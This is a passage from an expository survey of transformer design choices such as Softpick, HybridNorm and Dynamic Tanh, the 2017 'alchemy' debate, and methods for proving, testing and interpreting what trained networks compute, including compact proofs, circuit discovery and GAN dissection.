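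They first measured how much scores vary by chance. Three baseline runs that differed only in their random seeds scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, so they treat a gain of less than about half a percentage point as noise. Testing many modifications also makes a false success more likely. If none of the 19 had any effect and each had a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one false success would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. After correcting for this, they were left with two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm. They then retrained some of the models with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for seven of the modifications.

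| Modification | 1.2 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| ReLU² instead of SwiGLU | +0.49 | +0.93 |
| QK-Norm and GEGLU together | +0.34 | +1.69 |
| Hyper-connections | −2.03 | training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.12 | −18.03 |

HybridNorm's success at the smaller size is less certain than the correction implies, because it rests on one run and the calculation treats a standard deviation estimated from three baseline runs as exact. Softpick's result is more convincing, since all three of its runs beat all three baseline runs. The improvements at 3 billion parameters are all measured against the same single baseline run, so one unlucky baseline would have made every modification look better.

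Softpick modifies the softmax in attention. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, it subtracts $1/n$ from each of the $n$ attention weights and sets negative results to zero. With four positions and weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, only the first stays above zero, at 0.45. The new weights no longer sum to one, yet the softpick model was the best at the smaller size. Sigmoid attention, which also drops the requirement that weights sum to one, was the worst. The comparison is therefore evidence against any simple claim that attention weights must sum to one, but it doesn't show what sigmoid attention lacks. How bad sigmoid attention looks also depends on the measure, since its loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's and didn't reflect most of the damage.

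A ReLU² layer has no gate and just squares the output of ReLU, but it did at least as well as SwiGLU with the same number of parameters. Its advantage at the smaller size disappears after the correction. This may be connected to Shazeer's results, because a ReLU-gated layer whose two matrices are equal computes $\max(0, z) \times z$, which is the square of ReLU. Perhaps the multiplication helps and the separate gate matters less, but testing this guess would take models that differ only in whether the two matrices are tied.

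Components can also affect one another. QK-Norm, which normalises queries and keys, gained 0.53 points at the smaller size, and a method that suppresses distracting tokens gained 0.45. Together they gained only 0.23. The shortfall is small enough to be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that gains from separate papers add up.

Zhao and colleagues could not fit the complete hyper-connections design into their shared code, so they tested a partial version. Its poor result is weak evidence against the original design and even weaker evidence against the manifold-constrained version.

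### Dynamic Tanh in place of normalisation

A component can also become so standard that people stop testing whether they need it. Normalisation layers had reached roughly that position when Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced them with

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta.$$

Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, treats each number separately, without computing a mean or standard deviation. The learned weight $\alpha$ is a single number, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ rescale and shift as in ordinary normalisation. The idea came from plotting the inputs of layer normalisation against its outputs in trained transformers. In the deeper layers, the points formed an S-shaped curve like that of tanh. Layer normalisation is a straight line for any one token, but the line is flatter for tokens with extreme values because their standard deviations are large.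 Together, the lines for all the tokens trace out the S.

The two operations are still quite different, because DyT limits extreme values without bringing tokens to the same scale. If one token has entries 1 and $-1$ and another has entries 100 and $-100$, layer normalisation turns both into 1 and $-1$. DyT with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ turns the first into 0.46 and $-0.46$ and the second into almost exactly 1 and $-1$.

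The LLaMA models in the results below normally use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. The two image networks at the bottom normally use batch normalisation.

| Model and measure | With normalisation | With DyT |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 7B, training loss | 1.59 | 1.60 |
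| LLaMA 70B, training loss | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| VGG19, ImageNet accuracy | 72.7% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy | 76.2% | 68.9% |

For these transformers, then, computing statistics was not necessary, but some replacement was. Training collapsed with $\alpha$ alone, and removing $\alpha$ while keeping tanh lowered the accuracy of ViT-Base from 82.5% to 81.1%. Zhu and colleagues also found that $\alpha$ stayed close to the reciprocal of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs during training, so DyT learns a rough normalisation for the whole layer instead of an exact one for each token.

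The language models also needed a learned scaling factor at the input and a tuned starting value of $\alpha$, which had to be smaller in wider models. The failure on ResNet-50 remains unexplained. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may be because such networks, unlike transformers, normalise after every weight layer, but they did not test this.

Later work has both strengthened and limited the result. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested which properties the replacement function needs by changing one at a time in ViT-Base. Training failed if they shifted the function too far from zero, let it grow too fast or made it flat over a wide range around zero. Models using functions that rose and then fell still trained, but their accuracy dropped by about a percentage point or more. The researchers then compared 16 functions that passed these tests.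 The best was erf, an S-shaped curve related to the normal distribution, with 82.8% accuracy. Simply clipping the input to the range from $-1$ to 1 reached 82.3%, the same as layer normalisation.

Choosing the best of 16 candidates on a benchmark slightly inflates the winner's score there, but erf also beat layer normalisation on speech and DNA models, which were not used to choose it. On GPT-2, a small language model, it only matched layer normalisation. Chen and colleagues found that models with erf or tanh fitted their training data slightly worse than normalised ones, and suggest that the benefit comes from less overfitting.

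If so, the benefit should shrink as the data grows, and *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports this for a language model with 64 million parameters. After training on 1 million tokens, the loss on new text was 6.82 with DyT and 9.38 with layer normalisation, which had let the model memorise its training data. With 118 million tokens, DyT did worse, with a loss of 4.31 compared with 3.63 for layer normalisation. This is hard to reconcile with the LLaMA models, which did equally well with DyT on 200 billion tokens. Tuning may partly explain the difference, because the small model used $\alpha = 2$, and Zhu and colleagues found no language model that did best with a starting value above 1.

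Depth and the choice of optimiser may matter as well. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, call DyT fragile in deep networks and propose a version that computes exact statistics once per block, which restores part of what DyT removed. Their version trained 1.6% faster than RMSNorm. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) studies how such functions interact with the optimiser. It points out that normalisation preserves the ratio between two entries of a vector, whereas erf can turn inputs of 10 and 100 into almost the same output.

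*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm by a mathematical simplification. It also derives a slightly different function, based on $x/\sqrt{x^2 + 1}$, that treats extreme values more like true normalisation does. Chen and colleagues included that function among the 16 they tested, and it scored 82.3%, against 82.6% for tanh and 82.8% for erf. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that imitating normalisation more closely works better.

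### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, researchers began to argue publicly about whether it is acceptable to build on components like these. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. In the acceptance talk, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemists made advances in metallurgy, glass and medicine, but said they also held beliefs that later scientists had to discard. He thought such methods were fine for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a widely used component that people said worked by reducing internal covariate shift, without good evidence. He asked for more simple experiments and simple theorems.

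Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them. The telescope came before optical theory, and the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers had once neglected neural networks for years because there wasn't enough theory behind them, even though the networks worked.

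LeCun's historical argument is a good defence of using SwiGLU. A rule that every component must have a theory would have excluded it, and might also have encouraged more explanations like internal covariate shift, which sounded right but failed when Santurkar and colleagues tested it. But Rahimi had already accepted that unexplained methods can work. He worried about relying on them where failures are serious, and LeCun's steam engine example does not address that. Rahimi's request for simple experiments is also compatible with LeCun's view, since the following year's batch normalisation experiments were of this kind and people could keep using the component in the meantime.

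In 2018, Lipton and Steinhardt made a narrower complaint, that papers fail to separate explanation from speculation. They thought the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers and the rewards for quick publication might contribute. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarises one of the remedies as a separate section for speculation, so that readers don't confuse it with the findings. Shazeer's paper does well by this standard, because its appeal to divine benevolence can't be mistaken for a finding. The passage on the dip in Swish does less well, because it draws a conclusion about what matters from an observation about where inputs fall. This complaint seems the hardest to reject, because researchers can meet it with almost no effort and without giving up any component.

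### Predicting and diagnosing failures

A good score does not show which conditions it depends on. HybridNorm's result at 1.2 billion parameters gave no sign that it would fail at 3 billion. The larger model was deeper and wider, and training broke down in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Theory could have given a warning. HybridNorm normalises after the feed-forward layer instead of before it, and Xiong and colleagues had argued in 2020 that this arrangement becomes unstable in deep networks. Zhao and colleagues blame the same effect here. They may be right, but just before the breakdown the gradients were the same size as in the healthy baseline, so measuring the growing signals directly would make the diagnosis much more certain. A different learning rate might also have prevented the failure.

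The lack of a formal justification also makes a finished model's mistakes harder to trace. If a convolutional network changes its answer when an object moves by one pixel, an engineer knows from the proof of equivariance to look at the edges and the downsampling. If a model with SwiGLU gets a date wrong, she has no property of the layer to check. She could train another model with a different layer, but the two would differ in millions of weights, so a correct answer from the second would not show that SwiGLU had caused the error.

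DyT falls between these cases because the follow-up experiments identified a way it can fail. An engineer who suspects the layer is causing a problem can count how many of its inputs land on the flat parts of the curve, where different inputs produce almost identical outputs. A high count would give her a specific hypothesis, which she could test by changing $\alpha$ and retraining.

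## What can be proved or measured about the parts of a trained model

Anyone who has a network's weights can prove what it outputs for a given input by writing down every multiplication and addition in order. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it is a formal proof, but typically neither concise nor illuminating. If a language model gives the wrong date for a battle, the trace proves that these weights produce that date, but nobody could tell from it which other dates the model gets wrong.

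A more useful proof would cover many inputs and be much shorter than all their traces combined. The equivariance theorems do this, but they hold for every setting of the weights, so they don't establish what a particular model learned in training. A proof about one trained model has to use its weights, and keeping that proof short requires some knowledge of how those weights work.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

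Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers, trained from different random starting weights to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has a single attention layer with one head and no feed-forward layer. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 17 million, so running a model on all of them is feasible and proves its exact accuracy.

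Researchers worked out how one model finds the largest number in its input, then confirmed by measurement that the other models do it the same way. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, so after the softmax each number has about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.4$ times the weight of the number just below it. The head then copies whatever it attends to. With the input 21, 21, 21, 22, each 21 has 0.29 times the weight of the 22, so the 22 gets $1/1.87 = 0.53$ of the attention, more than the three 21s combined.

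This knowledge lets a proof skip cases. The head's output is a weighted average, so a model that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on mixtures of them. The simple inputs contain the largest number, the number in the last position and at most one other value. To cover 10, 30, 50, 20, for example, one checks inputs such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs treat the attention score as depending only on a number's size and bound the effect of everything else.

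Gross and colleagues assume the worst about anything a proof leaves out. For example, if a proof ignores how the last number affects the output, they assume the most harmful effect that any last number could have. The proof therefore guarantees a minimum accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 models. Its last column counts the values one would still have to measure to describe a model fully if the proof's assumptions are right.

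| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |
| Quadratic treatment of attention scores | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% | $2^{12}$ |

The cubic proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than 5 points lower. The next step reduces the operations by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points.

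*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), from the same series as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, recommends compact proofs for grading explanations found by other methods, because an accurate and simple explanation should give a high guarantee from a short proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. One group of their proofs approximates the table of attention scores by a single pattern, and the guarantee was higher for models whose tables were closer to a single pattern. In the clearest case, a straight line accounted for 41% of the variation.

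But the grade also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. In the sub-cubic proof, Gross and colleagues separate the average of a term from its variation before assuming the worst case. Without this trick, the guarantee drops from 70.2% to 34.9%, even though the number of operations and the unexplained values stay the same. A low guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is poor or that nobody has found a better proof yet.

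The main obstacle was noise with no known structure. A hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If they are right, the problem will be worse in deep networks, where errors pass through many more matrices. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case errors, though the result would no longer be a proof.

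### Testing an explanation step by step

Testing on a sample of inputs avoids the worst case. CRATE's derivation supplied a quantity to measure at each layer, but for most networks, researchers first have to propose what each part does. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) treat such a proposal as a program with one step for each part of the network, and give four axioms that it should satisfy.

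The conditions use two translations. One, $\alpha$, turns the network's activations into the program's symbols, and the other, $\gamma$, turns symbols back into activations. The first condition is that, for an input $x$ drawn at random,

$$\Pr\left[\alpha_i(\text{first } i \text{ parts of the network on } x) = \text{first } i \text{ steps of the program on } x\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

for every $i$. The second requires the same of each step on its own, when its input is the translated output of the part before. The third and fourth concern the final answer, which should rarely change when the program replaces the first $i$ parts of the network, or part $i$ alone.

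Errors can accumulate across steps, so checking each step alone is not enough. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could in the worst case be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues' well-known analysis of a network for modular addition had evidence for the separate steps but not for the steps combined.

Their own example is a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. Each problem is a list of ten conditions, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_3$", with up to five variables. The network has to determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables meets all ten conditions, and it was right on 99.76% of test problems. According to their explanation, the first layer sorts the input into its ten conditions. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to particular assignments that meet them all. There are only 32 possible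 assignments, so the network can check every one. The final output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is on.

For the first layer, the symbols matched on all 80,000 test problems, which puts the error rate below 0.004% with 95% confidence. However, replacing that layer with the program changed up to 4.2% of the final answers. The program had the ten conditions right, but translating the symbols back into activations loses details, some of which evidently affect the second layer.

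Palumbo and colleagues described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simple version, a neuron turns on if any choice on its list works. The other version uses a decision tree, which also accounts for choices that turn the neuron off. The figures are again upper limits with 95% confidence.

| Test | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of active neurons differs from the description | 30.9% | 18.2% |
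| Final answer changes when the program replaces everything up to these neurons | 0.29% | 1.28% |

A pattern counts as different if even one of the 34 neurons is wrong, so the average error rate per neuron is lower than these figures. If the neurons' errors were independent, 18.2% would correspond to about 0.6% per neuron. The decision trees describe the neurons better but preserve the final answers slightly worse, so someone who tested only the answers would choose the less accurate description of the neurons.

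The low figures in the second row also depend partly on amplification. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as on at 0.5 or above, but they set each active neuron to 2. Without this amplification, the replacement changed up to 13.5% of answers with the simple lists and 24.9% with the trees, so whether these neurons are on or off does not fully describe what they pass on.

The choice of what counts as a match matters even more in the modular addition network, whose intermediate values are continuous. Palumbo and colleagues confirmed the existing explanation with no mismatches, but for the middle step they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on all later steps. When they compared the values rounded to one decimal place, the upper limit on the error rate was 100%. They acknowledge that the looser comparison makes the test of the internal steps less informative. Ayonrinde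 and Jaburi accept the more general point that one can only interpret a network at some chosen level of precision.

### Turning units on and off

Image generators allow a more visible test of a component's claimed role. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied the convolutional generators of generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images by competing with a second network that tries to tell their images from real ones. Bau and colleagues call each channel of a layer a unit. A unit applies the same weights at every position, so it makes sense to ask whether one unit represents trees throughout an image.

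They first looked for units that are active where a certain object appears. A separate network marked the objects in each generated image, and they scored each unit by dividing the overlap between its active area and the marked object by the combined area of the two. If a unit is active on 40 pixels, trees cover 50, and the two areas share 30, the combined area is 60 pixels and the score is $30/60 = 0.5$. One unit in a network that generates images of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables, which varied in colour, material and shape.

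A match like this doesn't prove that the unit produces tables. It might respond to something that usually accompanies them. So Bau and colleagues intervened. They forced a set of units $U$ to zero and then to a fixed high value, and measured how much of the object $c$ appeared in each case:

$$\text{effect of } U \text{ on } c = \mathbb{E}[c \text{ with } U \text{ forced on}] - \mathbb{E}[c \text{ with } U \text{ forced off}].$$

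If trees cover 30% of the positions with the units on and 4% with them off, the effect is 0.26. (They also divide by how common the object is, so that rare objects can be compared with common ones.)

Objects tended to depend on several units. There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, so Bau and colleagues could not try them all. They gave every unit an adjustable degree of intervention and used gradient descent to find the degrees with the largest effect, adding a penalty for involving many units. In a generator of church scenes, switching off more of the tree units found this way removed more of the trees and left the buildings in place. The same units worked for every image. Switching on tree units at other positions made trees appear there, and switching off units that caused visual defects improved the pictures.

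These results are good evidence of a causal role, because the intervention works in both directions and on images that differ in other ways. They also illustrate how little a network's design determines what its units will match. In one generator with 14 convolutional layers, almost no unit in the first layer matched an object. Units in layers 4 to 7 often matched objects or their parts, and units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

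### Circuits with guarantees

Forcing a unit to zero may give it a value that it rarely or never takes in normal use, so later layers may react unusually. The same problem affects circuit discovery, the search for a small part of a network, called a circuit, that reproduces the network's behaviour on some task. Researchers remove parts one at a time by setting each to zero or to its average value, and they keep each removal if the output on some sample inputs stays about the same.

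A circuit can match the network on the sampled inputs but not on other inputs very close to them. Suppose a network computes $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and the only sampled input is 0.95. The second neuron outputs 0 there, so a circuit that omits it matches the network. But at 1.05 the network outputs 1.10 and the circuit outputs 1.05.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample check with a proof. They feed the same input to the full network and to a copy that contains only the circuit. They then use a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output over a range of inputs, to show that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. If the range in the example is 0.85 to 1.05 and the tolerance is 0.01, a circuit without the second neuron would fail this test.

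They compared the two methods on small image networks. For each dataset, they found 100 circuits with each method and checked how many stayed within the tolerance throughout a small range around the sample inputs. The circuits consisted of neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that stayed within tolerance | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Time per proved circuit |
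|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits stayed within the tolerance, which the method guarantees by removing a part only when the verifier confirms that the tolerance still holds. They were also only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, which could not have been known in advance. Most of the sampled circuits seem to have lacked just one to three parts.

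Setting removed parts to zero is an arbitrary choice, so Hadad and colleagues wrote a second set of proofs in which the removed parts could take any values they actually take for some input in the range. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by setting removed parts to zero or to their average passed, depending on the dataset. On MNIST, the proved circuits were also smaller, averaging 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20.

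The verifiers are slower than sampling, which takes less than a second, and they cannot yet handle the largest models. Their guarantee covers only small changes to particular images. It shows which parts are enough to reproduce the output, but not what those parts compute.

### Several explanations for one network

People usually prefer the smallest circuit, on the assumption that it is the easiest to understand. Hadad and colleagues use a toy example to show that "smallest" has several meanings. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

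$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six parts with $\oplus$. Two equal values cancel, so the result is $x_2$.

The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ also computes $x_2$, and it fails if any single part is removed. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $\{v_1\}$, which still computes $x_2$, so a method that removes one part at a time can stop too early. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ computes $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, and no smaller part of it does, although $\{v_1\}$ is the smallest circuit overall.

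Hadad and colleagues prove that removing parts one at a time avoids the first flaw if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, and they give conditions under which this holds. That still leaves two circuits, $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$. The first describes the network as copying $x_2$, and the second as mixing $x_2$ with $x_1$ and then removing $x_1$. The first is smaller, but the full network computes all six parts, so the difference in size is no evidence that the first is the better description.

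Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in networks they trained to compute simple functions such as XOR. The networks had two hidden layers of three neurons, which made them small enough for a computer to list and test every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the network's output perfectly, and a single circuit often had several consistent interpretations.

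They also tested explanations in the other direction, by starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "$A$ or $B$, but not both", with the intermediate values $P = A \text{ or } B$ and $Q = A \text{ and } B$. It can also be computed as "$A$ without $B$, or $B$ without $A$", which has different intermediate values. The standard test, from a framework called causal abstraction, replaces an intermediate value for one input with its value for another. For $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, the first algorithm has $P = 1$ and $Q = 0$ and returns 1. Replacing $Q$ with its value for $A = B = 1$, which is 1, makes the algorithm return 0. The tester then runs the network on both inputs, copies the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold $Q$ from the second run into the first, and checks whether the network's answer also changes to 0.

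Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on a trained XOR network, and both passed perfectly, each in several different places in the network. The interventions that worked well in the image generators therefore do not always single out one explanation.

This may be partly because the task is so small. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an intermediate value that is 0 or 1 can follow only $2^4 = 16$ patterns, and a wrong explanation can easily fit by coincidence. A wrong explanation of the 2-SAT network would have to fit 34 neurons on 80,000 problems. But larger networks also have many more groups of neurons that could match by chance, so the problem may not disappear with scale.

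Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about the map that translates activations into an algorithm's values. If that map can be any function, however complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm. For example, if a layer only passes on $A$ and $B$, a sufficiently flexible map can compute $A \oplus B$ itself, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the layer had computed it.

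Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which cannot compute XOR from $A$ and $B$. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. The restriction comes from a separate hypothesis that networks store information linearly. If some network doesn't, a linear map may miss an algorithm that the network implements. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the restriction there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. The same question applies to the translations in Palumbo and colleagues' axioms, although the ones in their examples are simple.

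Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary. Someone who wants to remove defects from generated images needs units that reliably remove them, and it doesn't matter if a second set works equally well. For those who do want a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria and combining several kinds of evidence. Palumbo and colleagues' conditions move toward stricter criteria, since they test the intermediate states as well as the answers. In their view, the swapping test used in causal abstraction does not directly check whether the internal states match.

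Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree more fundamentally, because they think a trained network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and survives interventions, it must be at least roughly right, since its success would otherwise be a miracle. This argument is persuasive for the 2-SAT network, but much less so for XOR, where perfect matches turned out to be common. Even if there is only one true explanation, the usual tests may not be enough to find it.

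### How layer normalisation gets in the way

In the networks that Gross and colleagues chose, the output scores are the sum of one contribution from the attention head and one from the skip connection. The compact proofs rely on this structure because a proof can then treat each contribution separately. The networks have no layer normalisation, and Gross and colleagues leave networks with it to future work.

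Layer normalisation makes it harder to divide the output among its causes. Suppose two earlier layers contribute $a = (4, -4)$ and $b = (2, -2)$ to the final vector, and the score for some word is the first entry after normalisation. The sum is $(6, -6)$, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 6, so the normalised vector is $(1, -1)$ and the score is 1. Dividing each contribution by 6 suggests that $a$ supplied 0.67 of the score and $b$ supplied 0.33. But removing $b$ leaves $(4, -4)$, which has standard deviation 4, so the score is still 1.

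With a fixed divisor of 6, removing $b$ would lower the score to 0.67, exactly as its share suggests. Researchers have therefore tried to remove layer normalisation from trained language models, including Heimersheim (2024) and Baroni and colleagues (2025), both using GPT-2 models. In a model with fixed divisors, each layer's direct contribution to the output scores is exact, but its indirect effects are not, because they pass through later layers that still contain softmax and activation functions. Dynamic Tanh computes no standard deviation, but it would not help here because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs.

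## Whether explaining a model requires justified components

Layer normalisation makes a trained network harder to analyse part by part, so a designer's choices affect how easily others can explain it. Some philosophers and climate scientists go further, holding that we can properly understand a network only if we know what its parts are for, or that we can learn about the world from it only if someone chose its parts for a theoretical reason. Others think the parts need no meaning of their own.

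Much of this disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. Knowing why a designer included a component may not explain what the trained model does across many inputs, or why it gave one particular output. Scientists often have further questions, such as what they can learn about the weather from a network that predicts it.

### Tracing errors to a component

In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on what the parts of a model do. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding means knowing how well a model performs, for example its error rate on a test. Statistical understanding means being able to relate its outputs to its inputs in a way that makes sense. Component-level understanding means being able to trace a failure or success to a part of the model. They argue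 that post hoc methods give only statistical understanding, and that physical climate models have earned trust partly because scientists can often trace the models' errors to a component.

Their main example is a study of atmosphere models that Gleckler and colleagues published in 1995. The researchers calculated how much heat the ocean would have to carry to balance the energy flows in the models. In the Southern Hemisphere, some of this heat went north towards the equator when it should have gone south towards the pole. They suspected the models' simulated clouds, because the effect of clouds on the Earth's radiation varied widely between models at the time. When they replaced the models' figures for this effect with observed ones and repeated the calculation, the heat flowed towards the poles.

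This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed one quantity and the error disappeared. However, they replaced the output of the cloud schemes, not the schemes themselves, and a good cloud scheme can produce bad clouds if another part of the model gives it the wrong humidity.

A later case is more conclusive. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues simulated the last ice age with the climate model CESM2. The simulation became unstable, which showed that the model was too sensitive. Scientists removed the instability by restoring an earlier version of the scheme for cloud droplets and ice crystals, then found and corrected some wrongly specified particle concentrations.

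O'Loughlin and colleagues find a similar case in machine learning. Fourier neural operators, which represent a weather map as a sum of waves, became unstable in forecasts of ten days or more. Researchers suspected that the Fourier transform, the step that finds the waves, was the cause. It treats the map as if its top and bottom edges were joined, so weather moving past the North Pole would reappear at the South Pole. A version that used spherical harmonics, which are waves defined on a sphere, stayed stable in forecasts of up to a year.

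In this case, the mathematics behind the component helped people find the fault. The Fourier transform has a sound derivation for a flat surface that repeats in both directions, but the Earth isn't such a surface. The derivation therefore fails the first of the five tests, which is whether the task has the stated requirement.

Attributing a success to one component can be harder. Beucler and colleagues built a climate network whose final layers enforce conservation laws, and it predicted total heating more accurately than networks without such layers. O'Loughlin and colleagues say the layer for energy conservation is "obviously the explanation". But they also report that a penalty in the loss function can reduce the same errors. The conservation law may well explain the improvement, but the layer is only one way to impose it.

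None of these cases shows that components must have a formal justification. The cloud schemes were inaccurate, but knowing their purpose was enough to find the errors. Bau and colleagues found units in trained image generators that produce trees. No designer had given the units that role, but O'Loughlin and colleagues still count them as components. Component-level understanding therefore requires parts with known roles, but people can discover those roles after training.

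### Conflicting explanations of an output

Post hoc methods mostly address why a model gave a particular output. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a network that increases the resolution of climate data. Its users computed saliency maps, which score each input by how strongly the output responds to small changes in it. The maps showed that the network relied most on air temperatures higher up when it predicted temperatures near the ground in North America. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how the network combines those temperatures.

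Different methods can also give conflicting explanations. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed had met such conflicts in their daily work. In an online study, 86% of the responses about how to resolve a conflict either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said the participant didn't know what to do. Each study had only 25 participants, so the percentages are imprecise, but the problem seems common.

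Krishna and colleagues also measured the disagreement directly by applying six methods to a network that predicts a defendant's risk score for reoffending from seven facts about the defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the facts tended to run in opposite directions for a number of defendants.

Justified components would not remove all of this disagreement. Suppose a model computes $3a + b$, and the input is $a = 1$ and $b = 10$. One method ranks inputs by the gradient, which is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so $a$ comes first. Another multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives 3 and 10, so $b$ comes first. Both rankings are correct, because the first method measures how much the output would change if an input rose by 1, and the second measures how much of the output each input supplies. The rankings would still differ if a designer had derived every part of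 the formula from first principles.

Krishna and colleagues found a pattern among the gradient methods that fits this example. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The gradient multiplied by the input agreed closely with integrated gradients, which gives the same answer for a linear model like this one if it starts from zero. Methods from different pairs mostly disagreed. The disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, a much simpler model, so complexity may add to the problem. The study is good evidence that practitioners need to say what they mean by "important", but weak evidence that they need justified components.

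Someone who asks about a single output may not need to know about components. If a bank's model would have approved a loan had the applicant earned £2,000 more, the bank can confirm this by running the model again with the higher income. The applicant learns what would have changed the decision, and knowing about the layers would not make that answer more accurate. An engineer who wants to stop the model from repeating a mistake elsewhere needs to know more than this.

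### The structure that training produces

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that explaining outputs one at a time is not enough. They want to know how a trained system works as a whole, so people can predict what it will do in new situations. But they say they are interested in the structure that emerges during training, not the architecture that programmers specify beforehand. Developers already know their networks' architecture, training algorithm and every weight, yet the networks remain opaque.

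One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A heatmap can show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied the network's internal structure found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written words. Once people know about these neurons, they can expect the same mistake with other objects and labels.

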